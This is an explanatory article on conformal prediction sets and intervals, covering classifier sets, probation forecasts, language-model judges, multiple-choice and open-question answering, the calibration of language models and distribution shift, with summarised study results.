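Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of error measure "the single most important decision" in implementing conformal prediction. If the error is 1 minus the label's probability, every case gets the same probability cutoff, so the misses tend to fall on the hard cases. Romano and colleagues instead proposed an adaptive error, which adds up the probabilities from the most likely label down to the candidate label. It includes a random adjustment that stops the sets from containing the true label more often than the target requires. Suppose three labels have true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the target is 50% coverage. The top label alone would give 60%, so the adjustment leaves the set empty one time in six, which reduces coverage to exactly 50%.

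Romano and colleagues tested the method on 1,080 samples from mice, using 77 features to assign each sample to one of eight classes. They trained on 500 samples and tested on 580, repeating this 100 times with a target coverage of 90%. All the methods reached about 90% coverage overall. The researchers then searched for the slice of the feature space with the lowest coverage, among slices containing at least a tenth of the cases, and measured coverage there on separate samples. The table also gives the average number of labels in the sets that contained the correct label.

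| Method | Neural network: worst slice | Neural network: labels | Random forest: worst slice | Random forest: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One probability cutoff | 83% | 1.00 | 80% | 1.22 |
| Split conformal, new error | 89% | 1.11 | 86% | 1.54 |
| CV+, new error | 91% | 1.04 | 91% | 1.36 |
| Jackknife+, new error | 91% | 1.03 | 89% | 1.30 |

As with numerical outcomes, fitting on nearly all the data gave smaller sets than splitting the data. The size of the sets still depends on how good the classifier is. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, simple classifiers trained on 500 or 1,000 images gave jackknife+ sets that have valid coverage but contain about seven or eight of the ten classes, so they rule out very little.

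### Two labels or "62% confident"

The nine classifiers in the example give Parkinson's disease an average probability of 0.62, so the clinic could instead report "Parkinson's disease, 62% confident". A doctor learns from this number how strongly the classifiers favour Parkinson's, which the set doesn't show. The set would be the same if all nine classifiers had given the three diagnoses probabilities of 0.48, 0.47 and 0.05.

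But the 62% doesn't show how the other 38% is divided. The set shows the doctor that atypical parkinsonism remains plausible and that "neither" is ruled out at the chosen error rate. The coverage guarantee holds even if the 62% is badly calibrated.

*Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (Kuchibhotla and Berk, 2021) compares single-label forecasts with conformal prediction sets, using data on 102,555 people on probation. A classifier forecast whether each person would have no arrest, an arrest for a nonviolent crime or one for a violent crime. Its designers weighted missed violence much more heavily than false alarms, so it forecast violence often. Forecasts of no arrest were right 81% of the time, forecasts of a nonviolent arrest 53% and forecasts of a violent arrest 31%. Conformal prediction instead fixes the overall error rate and lets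 the number of labels in each forecast vary.

Prediction sets with a fixed overall coverage rate can still mislead. In Kuchibhotla and Berk's forecasts, one person had probabilities of 0.19 for no arrest, 0.24 for a nonviolent arrest and 0.56 for a violent one. Their ordinary 70% set contained only "violent", although most forecasts of violence were wrong. Kuchibhotla and Berk then set a separate threshold for each forecast outcome, using only held-out people with that forecast. This guarantees 70% coverage among people with a forecast of violence, and it added "nonviolent" to the person's set.

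### Leaving examples out of the prompt

Refitting a large language model once per data point would take far too much computation. But many such models can learn a task from examples in their input without being retrained, so leaving out an example only requires running the model again.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Beam Selection for Embodied AI via In-Context Learning and Conformal Prediction*, built prediction sets with a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. The network chooses the best of 128 radio beams for a device at a given location, after seeing 19 examples of locations and their best beams. The method runs the network 19 times in parallel, leaving out a different example each time, and applies the jackknife-minmax rule. At α = 0.1, a beam stays in the set if its smallest error across the 19 runs is no larger than the errors on at least two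 of the left-out examples. In simulations, the sets consistently reached their target coverage.

The guarantee requires predictions that don't depend on the order of the examples, and Deng and colleagues designed their network to ignore that order. An ordinary language model reads its prompt in order, so its answers can change when the examples are rearranged. Shuffling the examples at random for each run, and using the same order to predict the left-out example and the new case, would restore the symmetry that the proof requires.

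*CAOS* (2026) makes a separate predictor from each example. It combines these predictors differently for each new case, so the errors lose the exchangeability that standard proofs rely on. The paper still proves that its leave-one-out method has coverage of 1 − α.

### A small model on top of a fixed one

Developers often use a language model as a judge to grade other models' answers, and want to know how a person would have graded them. They can keep the judge fixed and fit a small regression that predicts the human rating from the judge's output. With 200 human-rated answers, the jackknife+ needs 200 fits of this regression. These take almost no time, and with least squares a formula gives all of them from a single fit. The 1 − 2α guarantee then applies to the human rating of a new answer, provided the judge didn't learn from the 200 ratings.

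Studies have used such small models mainly to correct judges' scores, without building prediction sets. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), small models fitted with few human labels were more accurate and had lower calibration error than the judges' raw output. Putting human-rated examples in the judge's prompt worked poorly.

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) fitted several score corrections in folds, so each answer's score was corrected by a model that hadn't seen its human rating. The raw scores misjudged the average human rating by a median of 1.22 points, and by 3.23 points at worst. A linear correction reduced the median error to 0.001 points. But the corrected scores still misjudged the share of answers rated 7 or higher by a median of 11.6 percentage points, down from 24.0. A model that directly predicted whether the rating would reach 7 nearly eliminated this error.

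A constant that ignored the judge and used the average human result from the other folds also gave an accurate average, so an accurate average doesn't show that a judge can tell good answers from bad ones. Combining the judges' scores with human labels to estimate the average rating gave confidence intervals 1% to 12% wider than using human labels alone.

### Intervals for a judge's ratings

Split conformal prediction needs no refitting, so most work on language models uses it. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted human ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 from the probabilities a judge model assigned to each rating. They used half of each data set to build the intervals and half to test them, and averaged the results over 30 random splits. The table shows results for R2CCP, one of their better methods, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B as the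 judge and a 90% coverage target.

| What the judge rated | Average width | Coverage | Coverage after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: consistency | 0.69 | 90.4% | 91.6% |
| Summaries: fluency | 0.89 | 90.1% | 91.8% |
| Summaries: relevance | 2.00 | 89.8% | 93.0% |
| Summaries: coherence | 2.30 | 90.1% | 93.2% |
| Reasoning: e-SNLI | 1.85 | 87.9% | 92.4% |
| Reasoning: GSM8K | 1.88 | 85.3% | 86.9% |
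| Reasoning: DROP | 2.29 | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| Reasoning: CosmosQA | 2.94 | 87.0% | 90.6% |

The scale is 4 points wide, so an interval for coherence spans more than half of it. Rounding moves each end of the interval to a rating that people could give. This raised coverage because many missed ratings were just outside the interval, and it barely changed the average width. The midpoint of the interval was also a better estimate than the judge's score. For the fluency of summaries rated by GPT-4o mini, using the midpoint reduced the average error from 1.98 points to 0.49.

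Coverage probably fell short on the reasoning data sets partly because some step in the methods broke the theorem's conditions, for instance by using the same ratings to fit the intervals and to set their threshold. Sheng and colleagues suggest the cause was that those data sets had only about 200 answers each. A small held-out set makes coverage vary more between splits, but average coverage can't fall below the target if the method meets the conditions, and another method averaged only 72% on one of the reasoning sets. Random splits of one data set are exchangeable by design, so the splitting itself didn't break the conditions.

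Intervals are even less precise for judges that also take images as input. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) tested eight conformal methods with the judge LLaVA-Critic-7B. R2CCP had 90.0% coverage, with an average interval width of 3.05 out of a possible 4. Three other methods had nearly 100% coverage because their intervals spanned almost the whole scale. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) builds split conformal intervals from several judges instead of one.

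### Multiple-choice and open questions

A multiple-choice question has a short list of labels, so split conformal prediction works as it does for any classifier. With a weak model, the sets can be almost useless because they include most of the options. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) tested a one-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. At a 95% coverage target, a standard method's sets averaged 2.87 options for marketing and 3.42 for clinical knowledge. The paper's own method reduced these averages to 2.75 and 3.31. In *Data-Driven Calibration of Prediction Sets in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), another one-billion-parameter model produced sets with nearly all the options at a 90% target on MMMU, a test with images.

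Open questions have no list of possible answers, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. *TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) sampled 30 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. It used each group's share of the samples as its probability, and the prediction set contained every group whose share reached a threshold computed from held-out questions. The system also looked up passages before answering, and the set of passages could miss the relevant one. If the sets of passages and the sets of answers each miss 5% of the time, the combined sets miss at most 10%.

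This guarantee assumes that the search finds the right passage and that a correct answer is among the samples. Li and colleagues tested only questions that met both conditions. If the model produces a correct answer within 30 attempts for only 85% of questions, sets built from those attempts cannot reach 90% coverage. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) takes this limit into account. According to *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026), coverage can also be right on average but too high on easy prompts and too low on hard ones.

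### How well calibrated are language models?

Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), and before any further training, their next-token probabilities are typically well calibrated. These probabilities don't directly give a confidence for a whole answer, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing but start with different words. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured calibration over meanings instead. They sampled many answers per question, used another language model to reduce each answer to a short standard form, and took the share of the most common one as the confidence, so if 70% of the samples mean Paris, the confidence is 70%.

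The tests covered models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Mistral and Llama, on four data sets. Base models, which have had no training beyond predicting text, were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, which teaches models to be useful assistants, systematically broke this calibration. Letting a model reason step by step before answering also broke it, even in base models.

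Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by how models are trained. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when 70% of its samples agree. Making the answers it gives most often slightly less likely in those cases would improve its text predictions, so training should already have made this change if it is easy to learn. Learning it requires the model to estimate how likely each answer is before it starts writing. When it reasons step by step, it often can't predict which answer the reasoning will reach. The argument doesn't apply after instruction tuning, which has a different aim from predicting text. Parts of the explanation are proved, while others rest on weaker results and the study's experiments. The study predates the leading models of late 2026.

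Users can still add a calibrated score afterwards. *Pinocchio* (2026) trains a separate model to estimate whether a language model's answer is correct, without access to the language model's internals. On held-out questions, its scores had an expected calibration error of 0.023, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.019.

TRAQ builds its prediction sets from essentially the same quantity that Nakkiran and colleagues measured, the share of sampled answers that agree. For a base model that answers briefly, a share of 62% can serve as a calibrated confidence. After instruction tuning it may not, but conformal sets built from the shares keep their coverage because the threshold comes from errors on held-out questions. The sets can't include a correct answer that never appears in the samples, however, so further training that makes a model repeat one wrong answer would harm both the sets and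 the confidence scores.

### Are new questions like the held-out ones?

All these results depend on new questions resembling the held-out ones, and there are reasons to doubt that they do for language models. Researchers usually take held-out questions from benchmarks, where questions tend to be short and have clear answers. Real users may ask vaguer questions about other subjects, so a threshold that gives 90% coverage on exam questions is not guaranteed to give it on theirs. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) compares ordinary conformal sets with sets that adjust for such differences, using 17 subjects from MMLU.

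When training its model, *Pinocchio* left out five benchmarks at a time. The model separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well on those benchmarks as on the ones it had trained on. But this test measured only how well the scores rank answers. Scores can rank answers perfectly even if every score is too high, so the result doesn't show that the scores stay calibrated on unfamiliar questions.

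A conformal threshold also has to be recomputed when the model is updated, because it reflects the errors of one particular version. The developer can run the same held-out questions through the new version and compute a new threshold without collecting more labels. This fails if the new version was trained on those questions, because its errors on them will then be smaller than its errors on new questions, as in the naive interval. People who use a model over the internet may not know when the provider has changed it.

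Users change as well. A tool tested by programmers may later attract students, and people may stop asking easy questions once they trust the answers. Model judges also depend on the people who supply the ratings. If an interval is built for the average rating of three people, its coverage guarantee doesn't apply to one person's rating, which usually varies more, or to ratings from a new, stricter group.

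Romano and colleagues advise users to judge from their knowledge of the field whether exchangeability is reasonable. Kuchibhotla and Berk could argue that it is for probation, since judges decided the cases separately and the law changed little during the study period. For a public chatbot, it is safer to keep labelling a random sample of recent user questions. With a 90% target, about 200 such questions are enough to make coverage below 85% unlikely, as long as later questions come from the same mix.
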